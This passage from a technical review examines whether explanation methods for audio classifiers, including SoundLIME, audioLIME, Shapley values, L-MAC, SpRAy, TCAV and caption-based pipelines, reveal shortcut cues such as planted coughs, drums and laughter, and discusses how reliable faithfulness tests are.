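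Switching off one part at a time would have missed this. The output would have stayed at 0.90 whichever part was off, because either laughter or cheering is enough to keep it there. Random combinations include copies in which both are off.

The weighted sum doesn't fit these outputs well, though, because it can't represent a case where either laughter or cheering alone is enough. Its constant *w*₀ is 0.30, so it predicts 0.30 when everything is off, while the classifier gave 0.10. When laughter and cheering are both on, it predicts 1.10, which isn't a possible probability.

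### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are another way to divide the credit among the parts. The method starts with every part off, switches the parts on one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. A part's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In the example, laughter raises the output by 0.80 if it is switched on before the cheering and by nothing if it is switched on afterwards, so its value is 0.40.

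For *n* parts, the value of part *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other parts, and |*S*| is the number of parts in the set. The values always add up to the difference between the output for the full clip and the output with everything off, here 0.80. They equal the fitted weights in this example, but they can differ when three or more parts interact.

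Exact values require the output for all 2ⁿ combinations. Kernel SHAP, a common approximation, fits a weighted sum to a sample of copies. Its *π* depends on how many parts are off, and a constraint makes the weights add up correctly. The parts can be pieces of sound or measurements of a recording, such as its average loudness.

### What counts as a part?

SoundLIME can divide a clip by time, by frequency, or by both. Mishra and colleagues split one-second clips into ten segments of 100 milliseconds, which allows 1,024 combinations, and 1.6-second spectrograms into 24 time-frequency blocks, which allows almost 17 million. For each spectrogram, they tried a random sample of only 2,000 combinations, so repeating the procedure can select different blocks for the explanation. Larger samples made the explanations more stable, but a sample of 10,000 took about five minutes per clip on their computer.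 They considered 1,000 a good compromise between stability and time.

A block of the spectrogram often contains several sounds at once. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) therefore uses software that splits a song into sources such as vocals, drums and bass, and switches these on and off. This method, audioLIME, has only four to six parts per clip, so it can test all 16 to 64 combinations instead of a random sample. A listener can also play the part that mattered. However, the software can only separate types of sources chosen in advance, and the explanation doesn't show which aspect of a source the model used. For one real recording, audioLIME identified the piano as the reason a music tagger chose "jazz", but the tagger may have used the harmony, the rhythm or the sound of the instrument.

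Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, returned to 100-millisecond segments but used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, as the simple model. They made about 3,000 copies of each clip and replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the segments in each copy with silence or random noise, in blocks of one, three or five segments. They then fitted the forest to the classifier's log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), for these copies. A tree can represent "either laughter or cheering is enough" because it can branch on cheering only where laughter is off. But the forest's importance scores have no sign, so a segment that counts against the label can score as high as one that counts for it.

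An explanation method can single out a cue only if it divides the recording into parts that separate the cue from other sounds. An electrical hum runs through every time segment, so no segment would stand out, but dividing the recording by frequency could isolate the hum. *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (Kelly and Chockler, 2026) treats each frequency as a separate part. Its tool searches for a set of frequencies that is sufficient (the label stays the same when only these remain) and necessary (the label changes without them). Changing one frequency out of 240,000 altered the classification 58% of the time. This is evidence that the classifier is fragile, but not necessarily that it uses a shortcut, since a frequency that changes one decision may have no particular link to the label in the training data.

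*Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* reports that SoundLIME's explanations of a singing detector also change with the content used to replace switched-off parts of the input. This is one of several reasons to doubt whether explanations are faithful to the model.

### Gradients and relevance

Anyone with access to a network's internals can explain a decision without making thousands of copies of the input. The simplest method computes the gradient of the output with respect to each spectrogram cell, which is how fast the output would change if the energy in that cell changed slightly. A saliency map highlights the cells with large gradients.

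Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, so they can miss redundant cues for the same reason that switching off one part at a time can. In the invented example, slightly reducing the laughter would hardly affect the output. Integrated gradients address this by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral input, such as silence, to the actual clip.

*The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) applies two other methods to detectors of fake audio. Grad-CAM uses gradients in the network's final layer to highlight regions of the spectrogram. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total the same. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit's score of 4, they receive a relevance of 3 and 1, and the method then divides each share among that input's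 own inputs.

*AudioMNIST* (2018) used relevance propagation to show that a network that identified speakers' gender from spectrograms relied mainly on lower frequencies. The pitch of the voice is in that range, which is reassuring, but a low hum that was more common in one group's recordings would also appear there. For networks that receive a raw waveform, the method assigns relevance to individual samples, which mean little to a person. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) shows how to convert this into relevance for frequencies, or for time and frequency together.

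Mishra and colleagues compared the two families of methods on a neural network that detects singing. On average, SoundLIME's three most important blocks contained 46.5% of the cells that a saliency map highlighted. Three blocks chosen at random from the 24 in the spectrogram would contain 12.5% on average. But the agreement for individual clips ranged from less than 10% to 100%, and we can't tell which method was wrong without knowing what the network used.

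### Explanations to listen to

Most people can't recognise a sound from highlighted cells in a spectrogram. *Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home monitoring system that reports an alarm while a dog is barking and a baby is crying. Its owner would want to hear the sound that triggered the report on its own.

Their method first learns a dictionary of typical spectral patterns from the training audio. It approximates each spectrogram as

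*X* ≈ *WH*,

where each column of *W* is a pattern and each row of *H* records how strongly that pattern is present over time. A second network, the interpreter, reads the classifier's hidden layers and produces *H*. Its training has two main goals: *WH* must reproduce the clip, and a simple weighted sum of the averaged values in *H* must reproduce the classifier's output. The patterns that contribute most to this sum are the explanation, and the software turns them back into sound. The contributions are exact for the interpreter, but they describe the classifier only as far as the interpreter imitates it well.

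Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, dispense with the dictionary. In their method, L-MAC, a decoder reads the classifier's deeper layers and outputs a mask *M*, which selects cells of the spectrogram *X*. The decoder's training minimises

*λ*_in · *L*(*f*(*M* ⊙ *X*), *y*) − *λ*_out · *L*(*f*((1 − *M*) ⊙ *X*), *y*) + *R*(*M*),

where ⊙ multiplies cell by cell and *L* is large when the classifier *f* gives label *y* a low probability. The first term therefore rewards a mask whose selected sound still gets the label, and the second rewards leaving behind a remainder that doesn't. A mask that kept the whole clip would satisfy both, so *R* penalises large masks. The label *y* is the classifier's own answer, not the correct one. This is essential for finding shortcuts, because the mask has to account for mistakes as well.

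To play the selection, L-MAC reuses the phase (the timing of the sound waves) of the original mixture, which causes audible artefacts. Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *LMAC-TD* by adding a network designed for separating sounds, which outputs a waveform directly. They tested several methods on a classifier of everyday sounds, using mixtures of two clips. The table shows how often the selected sound alone received the original label, and how far the score for that label fell when the selected sound was removed.

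| Method | Same label from the selection | Fall in score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 12% | 0.06 |
| SHAP | 14% | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 26% | 0.12 |
| Grad-CAM | 0% | 0.25 |
| Listen to Interpret | 35% | 0.20 |
| L-MAC | 81% | 0.39 |
| LMAC-TD, best overall version | 87% | 0.41 |

Grad-CAM's 0% is probably an error, because its selections raised the classifier's confidence in the original label for 14% of the clips. The two L-MAC methods have the best scores by a clear margin, but they are trained to optimise almost exactly what these columns measure. Saliency maps, in contrast, were not designed to produce sound that a classifier could recognise by itself.

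LMAC-TD's large lead over L-MAC on the benchmark's ordinary noisy clips, 91% against 42% in the first column, may not be real. Four of L-MAC's seven published figures for those clips are about half the corresponding figures for the mixtures, including the complexity of its masks (4.71 and 9.61), while LMAC-TD's complexity is about the same on both (10.53 and 10.35). Somebody may have accidentally halved those four figures, although the other three don't follow this pattern.

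Nineteen people also rated explanations of nine clips and preferred LMAC-TD. They judged the sound quality and how well each explanation matched the part of the clip associated with the predicted class. The second criterion is unsuitable for detecting shortcuts, because if a classifier recognised dogs by a ticking clock, a faithful explanation would contain the ticking and listeners would rate it poorly.

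An explanation should also depend on the label it explains. *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (2024) extends L-MAC to models that compare a sound with any text description. When the text was unrelated to the recording, the new method returned an almost empty mask, while a version of Grad-CAM highlighted much the same regions regardless of the text.

### Drums planted among guitars

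Planted shortcuts are a better test because researchers know what the explanation should contain. To test audioLIME, its designers trained networks on two-second mixes to distinguish guitar from piano. The shortcut was drums, which accompanied every guitar but no piano in the training data. Some versions of the data also included bass, or bass and strings, in both classes.

The networks were right more than 99% of the time when the test mixes followed the same rule. When drums accompanied the pianos instead, accuracy fell to 12.6% for one kind of mix and 4.6% for the other. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks usually classified the mixes by the drums even when a piano was playing.

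AudioLIME gave drums the largest weight in more than 99% of the reversed mixes that the networks classified as "guitar". This was true for several separation programs and for the original separate tracks. No source stood out with untrained networks, so the method wasn't simply favouring drums.

This was an easy case, however, because the shortcut dominated the decision and the method had only a handful of parts to choose from, one of which was exactly the planted cue. The percentages also cover only the "guitar" answers. When a network calls a guitar "piano" because there are no drums, switching off the sounds that are present can't directly reveal that the missing drums led to the answer.

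### Coughs planted in happy speech

To test whether an explanation method could find when a cue occurs in a recording, Bolaños and colleagues used IEMOCAP, a collection of emotional speech. They added a cough at a random point to every utterance labelled "happy" and to no others, then trained a network to recognise four emotions. Its AUC for "happy" was 0.943, compared with 0.761 for a network trained on the original recordings.

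They then applied their random-forest explainer, with silence as the replacement. Its importance scores ranked segments containing the cough above the others with an average AUC of 0.92. In a five-second clip with 50 segments, five of them containing the cough, each cough segment would rank, on average, below three or four of the 45 segments without the cough.

One published example compares explanations of both networks for the same clip. The most important region is the cough for the network trained with coughs and the word "great" for the other network, with smaller peaks at "right", "fully approve" and "wonderful". The cough also has some importance for the second network, probably because that network had heard few coughs in training and its output changed when one appeared. A loud, unusual sound can therefore attract importance without being a shortcut. It would help to know how well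 the second network's explanations locate coughs on average, since only the difference between the two networks' averages reflects what the first network learned from the planted cue.

Bolaños and colleagues argue that such explanations would expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. This is plausible for coughs, which are short, easy to recognise and out of place in happy speech. But a developer would still need to examine more than one clip to notice that coughs kept appearing, which is why Bolaños and colleagues later combined explanations across a whole class in their 2026 work.

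### Which method locates sounds best?

The same 2025 paper compares explainers on five tasks where the target sound's position is known: counting kick drums, spotting the word "little", and detecting speech, music and dogs. The measure is again the average AUC for ranking segments inside the target sound above those outside it. The researchers used only clips that the models classified correctly and, for the last three tasks, only those with fairly high scores.

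The random forest came first on all five, ahead of an ordinary weighted sum, as in LIME, and a version of Kernel SHAP, which came last on the drums. All the methods did much better than chance and were almost perfect at finding the word "little". Noise worked better as the replacement for the drums, and silence worked better for speech, music and dogs. The SHAP results need some caution because the researchers dropped one of the method's constraints, which they found made the results much worse. Without it, the weights were no longer guaranteed to be close to true Shapley values.

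This benchmark gives explanations higher scores for pointing to the target sound, which is valid only if the model uses that sound. An explainer that correctly exposed a shortcut would lose points. Limiting the test to correct answers doesn't solve this, since shortcuts produce correct answers too. The drum and single-word tasks are the least prone to this problem, because the researchers built the drum sequences themselves and few sounds in a sentence reliably accompany the word "little". A model may also need only part of a sound. When the researchers counted only the first quarter of a second of each kick drum, the forest's score rose to nearly 1 and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

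### A singing detector that may follow the instruments

Mishra and colleagues used SoundLIME to examine two detectors trained on real songs from Jamendo. One was a single decision tree with an accuracy of 71.4%, and the other was a random forest with 76.3%. (This forest was the classifier under examination, not the simple model that explained it.)

In two clips that the tree correctly labelled as singing, most of the segments behind the decision contained both a voice and the strong onset of an instrument. To find out whether the voice or the onset mattered, the researchers chose two clips in which the singing lasted only 0.4 seconds. The table numbers the ten segments of each clip from 0 to 9 and lists the three most important ones for each detector.

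| Segments with singing | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 6, 5, 3 | 0, 2, 6 |
| 6–9 | 0, 4, 6 | 6, 9, 8 |

In each clip, only one of the tree's three segments contained singing, about what three random picks would give. Two of the forest's three segments contained singing in the first clip, and all three did in the second. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the tree fails to generalise. That is a lot to conclude from a few clips of one song, but other evidence makes it believable. The single loudness threshold that Schlüter and Lehner tried on Jamendo reached 68.7%, so the tree could reach its accuracy without having learned much about voices. One of the tree's inputs measures the energy of the sound, which also rises suddenly when an instrument starts playing.

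The explanations were useful because they suggested a cue, instrumental onsets, that the researchers hadn't set out to test. Adding drum hits to music without singing would test whether the tree relies on onsets. If it does, false detections should increase.

### Loudness in TORGO

Jouaiti and Ma followed an explanation with an intervention. Their dysarthria classifiers had scored well on TORGO even without any speech. To find out why, they computed Shapley values for the classifiers that used the 88 eGeMAPS measurements, treating each measurement as a separate part of the input. The most important measurements were related to loudness.

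Loudness depends on the microphone's position, the recording level and the distance to the speaker, so it is a plausible shortcut. Loudness could also be a sign of the illness, because people with dysarthria often speak too quietly or too loudly. A Shapley value measures how much the classifier relied on loudness but does not show why loudness differed between patients and controls.

Jouaiti and Ma then applied root-mean-square normalisation, which divides each recording by the square root of its average squared sample value and so gives all recordings the same average power. These are the weighted F1 scores before and after:

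| Input | Original level | Normalised level |
|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| First second | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Non-speech only | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The test set had only about three speakers, so the small increases are not meaningful, but there is no sign of the drop expected if the classifier had needed the overall level. For full recordings, the most important measurements were now the variability of a vocal resonance and of one aspect of the spectrum's shape. The classifier seems to have had several cues that could replace one another, like the laughter and cheering in the invented example.

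Alternatively, normalisation may not have removed the loudness cue from the non-speech segments. Schu and colleagues estimated that the signal-to-noise ratio was 6.1 decibels lower for TORGO's patients than for its controls. If Jouaiti and Ma normalised whole recordings before removing the speech, both groups' speech would be at roughly the same level, and the patients' background noise would be about 6 decibels louder than the controls'. If they normalised only the non-speech segments, the average noise level would be equal, but the character of the noise and its changes over time would remain.

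The most important measurements also differed considerably between classifiers trained on full recordings, first seconds and non-speech. Jouaiti and Ma take this as a sign that the classifiers don't rely on stable, clinically meaningful properties of speech. But many of the 88 measurements overlap, and with so few speakers, training could easily select different ones each time even if they all reflected the illness. Jouaiti and Ma could have tested whether the original classifier depended on the recording level by changing only the level of the test recordings, without retraining the classifier.

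## Can explanations of single clips reveal a shortcut shared by a whole class?

An explanation of one clip is weak evidence about how a model treats the rest of the class. If the explanation highlights laughter in a clip of applause, that clip may be unusual, and if it highlights clapping, the clip may contain no laughter. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that some explanations can look valid even when a model relies on a shortcut, because not every input contains the spurious cue.

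It is easy to miss a shortcut by checking the explanations of only a few examples. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about one fifth of the horse pictures. Someone who checked the explanations of five random horse pictures would have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of seeing no tag. With ten pictures, the chance would still be 11%.

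People can also misread the explanations they look at. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures with written captions and showed 50 people saliency maps for four pictures at a time. The participants correctly judged whether a network relied more on the picture or the caption 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

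A class-level explanation tries to avoid both problems by describing the cues that a model uses across many clips of one class.

### Clustering the explanations

Lapuschkin and colleagues sort explanations into groups automatically, with a method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture in a class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the maps, which makes the comparison faster and less sensitive to small differences.
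3. Measure how similar each map is to the others.
4. Link each map to its most similar neighbours, and find groups with many links inside them and few between them.
5. Look at pictures from each group and work out what the model used.

One possible measure of similarity for step 3 is

*s*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / 2*σ*²),

where *h*ᵢ is the map of picture *i* written as a list of numbers and *σ* controls how fast the similarity falls with distance. Identical maps have a similarity of 1.

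SpRAy found four groups among the horse pictures. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it used a source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The researchers confirmed the shortcut by pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, which changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

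SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. A neural network trained on the same collection needed square pictures, so the software padded the borders. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise them.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that SpRAy can in principle start from any explanation method, so developers could apply it to audio. It should work well for cues with a fixed position, such as a hum at one frequency or silence at the start of a clip. Laughter is harder because it can occur at any moment. Two maps that highlight laughter at different times would barely overlap, and SpRAy might put them in different groups. Delzer and Bender recommend using relevance from deeper layers of the network, which may help if those layers respond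 more to the type of sound than to its timing.

They also found that SpRAy worked poorly when the cue was complex or when exceptions to the spurious correlation were very rare. In one of their image datasets, the cue for blond hair was the person's gender. A network has to infer gender from many smaller features, and the maps no longer formed clear groups.

### Testing a named concept

Kim and colleagues take a different approach, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The user names a concept and the method estimates whether the model is sensitive to it. To test whether an applause classifier uses laughter, the steps would be:

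1. Collect some clips with laughter and some random clips.
2. Run them all through the network and record the activations (the internal values) at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept vector, *v*.
4. For each applause clip *x*, calculate how the network's applause score *h* would change if its activations *f*(*x*) moved slightly in that direction: *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*.
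5. Report the share of applause clips for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

If *S* were positive for 45 of 50 applause clips, the score would be 0.9. A tiny positive effect counts as much as a large one, so this score doesn't mean that laughter accounts for 90% of the decision. Even random clips produce some vector, so the user repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with different random clips, and discards the concept if the average score isn't significantly different from 0.5.

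In the experiment with captioned pictures, Kim and colleagues estimated what each network relied on by testing it without captions. TCAV scores closely matched these results. This was true even for taxis, where the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption even when the caption was always correct.

In *Concept-Based Techniques for "Musicologist-friendly" Explanations in a Deep Music Classifier*, Foscarin, Hoedt and colleagues (2022) applied the method to music. Their network identified 13 composers from piano rolls, which are grids of notes rather than audio. One concept was the Alberti bass, a broken-chord accompaniment typical of the classical period. It raised the network's score for Mozart, as expected, but also for Bach and Brahms. Foscarin and colleagues suggest that the vector may have captured something else, since all their Alberti bass examples also had simple harmony.

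Another of their results is close to circular. Contrapuntal texture, in which several independent melodies sound together, raised the score for Bach, but all the examples of this concept were Bach fugues. The vector could therefore represent anything that distinguishes Bach from other composers.

More varied examples would help. In *ConceptCaps*, Sienkiewicz, Neumann and Modrzejewski (2026) generated about 21,000 music clips from controlled lists of attributes and used them to test a genre classifier trained on GTZAN. Slow tempo scored about 0.8 for classical music and acoustic guitar about 0.9 for country. The researchers conclude that the network had learned musically meaningful concepts. That may be true, but a network can respond to acoustic guitar and also recognise the album. These scores don't rule out the shortcuts known in GTZAN, because the study didn't test the sound of particular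 artists or the inaudible low frequencies.

In *Beyond Genre*, Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025) looked for possible shortcuts directly. They learned concept vectors for the singer's gender and language in four audio encoders, using examples balanced by genre. They then measured how often each genre's tracks fell on the "female vocals" side of the boundary. The test tracks were also balanced, so an encoder that kept gender separate from genre should score 0.5. MERT, an encoder trained on music, scored well below that for metal, rock and hip hop, and above it for soul and R&B. Gender and genre therefore overlap in MERT's features, so a classifier trained on those features might use gender as a cue for genre. The experiment didn't include a classifier, so it doesn't show whether any classifier does this.

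Concept vectors also have technical weaknesses. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that they can be inconsistent between layers, mix several concepts, and depend on where in the input the concept appears. But their main limitation for finding shortcuts is that somebody has to suspect the concept first. Foscarin and colleagues warn that a user might have to try "a potentially infinite number of concepts".

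### Concepts without names

Software can also extract recurring patterns from a network's activations without being told what to look for. Sounding Future's *Concept-based Explanations for Music Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes this for a network that sorts music into four emotions. To check whether the patterns meant anything to people, the researchers played 13 listeners three clips in which a pattern was strong and one in which it was weak. The listeners picked out the odd clip 76% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, though the rate for individual patterns ranged from 31% to 100%. A person still had to listen to the clips to name each pattern.

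*Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) describes a method for attaching named acoustic concepts to individual units inside an audio classifier. Like TCAV, the method needs access to the network's internals, which developers of commercial systems rarely provide.

### Captions for the important segments

The 2026 pipeline of Bolaños and colleagues needs only the classifier's outputs, and produces names without a person listening to every clip. It relies on large audio-language models, which take audio and text and answer in text. The steps are:

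1. Explain 30 clips from the class with the random-forest method, which gives each 100-millisecond segment an importance score.
2. Keep the most important tenth of each clip and replace the rest with silence. A ten-second clip would keep about one second of sound, possibly in scattered pieces.
3. Ask six audio-language models to describe what remains.
4. Give each model's 30 captions to a text-only language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and ask for five concepts that represent the class.
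5. Ask the same language model how many of the six lists contain an equivalent concept, and keep those found in at least three.

Under the instructions for step 4, a concept must recur in several captions and be absent from the other classes. For an ambulance class, "siren wail" would qualify, but "street noise" would not if it also appeared in other city sounds. The language model also has to merge different descriptions of the same sound.

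The researchers tested the pipeline by planting shortcuts using real recordings from AudioSet Strong, a part of AudioSet with labels for when each sound occurs. They paired five target sounds with sounds that naturally accompany them, and built two datasets for each pair. The accompanying sound was absent from every clip in the clean dataset, while in the planted dataset it occurred in all the target clips and no others. The two datasets differed only in their target clips, of which each had 500.

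### Which shortcuts did the models learn?

The researchers trained one classifier on each dataset and tested each one on both kinds of clip. The score is again the average of target and non-target recall.

| Target and accompanying sound | Clean model, clean clips | Clean model, accompanied clips | Planted model, accompanied clips | Planted model, clean clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.899 | 0.801 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
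| Dog, clock | 0.856 | 0.821 | 0.791 | 0.797 |
| Bird, wind | 0.762 | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car, male speech | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.847 | 0.579 |

Bolaños and colleagues count a shortcut as learned if the planted model does significantly worse on clean clips than on accompanied ones. Applause, bird, car and liquid meet this criterion, but dog does not. The liquid model has the largest drop.

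This criterion uses only the last two columns, so it ignores any difference in difficulty between the two sets of target clips. The clean models' results show such differences. The clean applause model did worse on clips with laughter and the clean bird model did better on clips with wind, although neither had learned to associate the accompanying sound with its target. To correct for this, the next table subtracts each clean model's advantage on accompanied clips from the planted model's.

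| Target | Planted model's advantage | Clean model's advantage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | 0.075 | −0.098 | 0.173 |
| Dog | −0.006 | −0.035 | 0.029 |
| Bird | 0.176 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Car | 0.130 | 0.006 | 0.124 |
| Liquid | 0.268 | 0.000 | 0.268 |

By this measure, the applause model relied on laughter more than the original comparison suggests. Nearly half of the bird model's drop could be due to the windy clips being easier, and with about 50 bird clips in each test, the remaining 0.093 could plausibly be due to chance. The subtraction is also imperfect because laughter was unfamiliar to the clean applause model, so some of that model's loss may come from domain shift instead of harder clips.

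The evidence for a learned shortcut is therefore strongest for liquid and weakest for bird.

### What did the captions reveal?

The table lists every concept that passed the agreement test, with the number of audio-language models that agreed.

| Pair | Clean model | Planted model |
|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | Beep (4), applause (3), crowd noise (3), explosion (3) | Laughter (5), applause (4) |
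| Dog, clock | Dog barking (6), animal sounds (3) | Dog barking (6), sneezing (4), grunting (4), whimpering (4) |
| Bird, wind | Bird chirping (6) | Bird chirping (4), continuous sound (3) |
| Car, male speech | Car engine (4), vehicle horn (3) | Male speech (5), car engine (4) |
| Liquid, female speech | Water flowing (5) | Speaking (4), water splashing (3) |

The pipeline named three of the four learned shortcuts (laughter, male speech and speaking), but for wind it produced only "continuous sound". Bolaños and colleagues argue that this would still lead an auditor to listen to the clips and identify the wind. They report no false alarms. The clean models' lists all included the target and none included the accompanying sound, and no clock appeared for the dog model.

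"Continuous sound" may be vague partly because steady wind, like an electrical hum, runs through every time segment, so perhaps no segment stands out. The captions mattered too. One of the six audio-language models, Audio Flamingo Next, named the wind, but the agreement rule discarded its answer because the other five had not. On its own, this model would have found the expected concept in all ten cases. But a developer couldn't have known this in advance, and the weakest model, Qwen3-Omni, found it in only six.

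### Did the explanations do the work?

The researchers emphasise that the shortcut concepts were absent from the clean models' lists. But they appear to have explained the clean models' decisions on clean clips, which contained no laughter or speech of the relevant kind. If so, those concepts could hardly have appeared, whatever the models relied on. Their absence would be good evidence if the researchers had explained both kinds of model on the same clips.

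Laughter was in every planted applause clip, so six captioners might well have mentioned it even if the model didn't rely on it. A better control would be to explain the clean applause model on clips with laughter. If "laughter" still came up, the pipeline would be describing the clips and not the model's decisions. Another control would be to keep a random tenth of each clip instead of the most important tenth. The paper reports neither comparison.

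This is more of a concern when sounds overlap. If people laugh and clap at the same time, a segment that matters because of the clapping also contains laughter, and the captions can mention both.

The dog model is the only control in which the accompanying sound, a clock, was present but apparently unused. The pipeline passed because its list did not include a clock. However, a clock may be quieter than a bark, so captioners might have missed it even if the model had used it. One pair is too few to estimate how often the pipeline would wrongly report that a model uses a sound that happens to be in its clips.

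### How much does agreement prove?

Requiring three of six models to agree should remove some errors, but others remained. Three models described applause as an explosion. The "beep" in the clean applause model's list probably came from the pipeline itself, because half of the 30 explained clips had music-related tags and a fragment of music surrounded by silence can sound like a beep. Bolaños and colleagues attribute "sneezing" to a misheard small dog. None of these counted as a false alarm under their criterion, but a developer who didn't know the right answers would have had to investigate them.

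The six models aren't independent either. Audio Flamingo 3, Audio Flamingo Next and Music Flamingo belong to one family, and a mistake shared by those three would be enough to pass the test. One language model also both writes the concepts and determines which are equivalent, so its biases affect both steps. It might treat two different sounds as the same, or fail to match two phrases that mean the same thing. People could check this fairly quickly, because ten classifiers, six captioners and five concepts per list give only 300 short phrases for the target classes.

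The planted shortcuts were also easier to find than many real ones would be. Each accompanying sound was in every target clip and no others, so the instruction to discard concepts found in other classes could never remove the shortcut. In an ordinary collection, laughter might be in 60% of applause clips and 15% of the rest. A classifier could still learn to use it, but the language model might discard "laughter" for the same reason as "street noise". A cue like the source tag, present in a fifth of the class, would be in only about six of 30 clips and might not make the list of five concepts. Testing the pipeline at several strengths of correlation, as Lin and colleagues did with their synthetic melodies, would help.

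### What is left to the auditor

Bolaños and colleagues knew which sounds they had planted, so they could mark "laughter" as spurious. An auditor would receive only the list of concepts, and would have to decide which describe real sounds, which of those the model uses, and which are unacceptable for its purpose.

"Crowd noise" in the clean applause model's list is a realistic example, because nobody planted it. Bolaños and colleagues count its discovery as a strength of the pipeline, which can reveal shortcuts they hadn't set out to create. Crowd noise may be a shortcut, since most of the explained clips had crowd-related tags. But most applause comes from crowds, so the captions could also just be describing what was in the clips. To find out, the researchers could test the model on applause with and without a crowd, using a second model to control for difficulty.

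## When do explanations mislead about shortcuts?

The "crowd noise" in the applause explanations could mislead a developer in two ways. The explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that the classifier doesn't actually use crowd noise. Or it may be faithful, but the developer doesn't recognize crowd noise as a shortcut because crowds and applause go together. Tests of faithfulness can catch only the first problem, because an explanation that correctly identifies a shortcut should pass them.

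### Insertion and deletion tests

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, describe the two usual tests, which they apply to speech recognition. A deletion test starts with the full recording and removes the parts that the explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the model's performance should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with a fully masked recording and puts the same parts back, so performance should recover quickly. The drop after removing the top *k* parts of a clip *x* is

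Fid(*k*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without its top *k* parts).

Suppose masking the tenth of a clip that an explanation ranks most important lowers a model's score for "dog" from 0.90 to 0.30, while masking a random tenth lowers it only to 0.85. That would support the explanation. Ranjan and colleagues treat such results as proxy evidence and warn that masking can break the continuity of speech.

Removing a part means putting something else in its place, and the model responds to the replacement too. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, tested three replacements on 1,100 clips from AudioSet. When they replaced the whole clip, a classifier called AST gave these labels:

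| Replacement | Most common top label | Clips | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Silence | 1,100 | 0.61 |
| Each frequency's average level | Mains hum | 857 | 0.69 |
| Random noise | White noise | 969 | 0.47 |

The second replacement is a particular problem when looking for shortcuts because it can leave them in place. If a clip contains a perfectly steady hum, replacing each frequency with its average level leaves the hum unchanged. A deletion test would then suggest that the hum doesn't matter, even if the classifier used nothing else.

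The researchers also masked random parts of each clip. The classifiers score 527 labels, so each output is a point in 527-dimensional space. If putting sound back only moved the output from "fully masked" towards "original", the points would lie on a straight line between the two. On average, the distance from that line was 41% to 77% of the total movement, depending on the classifier and the replacement. LIME and similar methods track the score of a single label, so they miss most of this deviation. But the replacement doesn't cause all of it. Masking the dog in a clip of a dog and a car should make "car" more likely, which also moves the output off the line.

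Training on spectrograms with blanked-out stretches can reduce the problem. Two of the classifiers differed only in whether they had trained this way. With zeros as the replacement, the distance from the line varied about half as much for the classifier that had, but the other two replacements showed little improvement. For programs that detect faulty machines, *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes estimating how the model would respond if the highlighted part sounded normal. This keeps the audio more plausible, but it can't expose a hum that is also in the "normal" sound.

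García-Peguinho and colleagues warn that tests of explanations can also be circular, because an explanation scores better when the test uses the same replacement that was used to produce it.

### Removing frequency bands from machine sounds

A similar circularity affects a test by Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*. Their model gives higher scores to machines that sound abnormal, and they tested it on 14 types of machine, such as fans and gearboxes. They split the frequencies up to 8,000 Hz into five equal bands, zeroed one band at a time, and measured how much the score changed. They then used a rank correlation to compare these changes with the average importance that four explanation methods gave each band. As with Kendall's τ, a correlation of 1 means identical orderings.

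| Method | Overall correlation | Lowest for any machine | Highest for any machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 | 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 | 0.922 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 | 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.751 |

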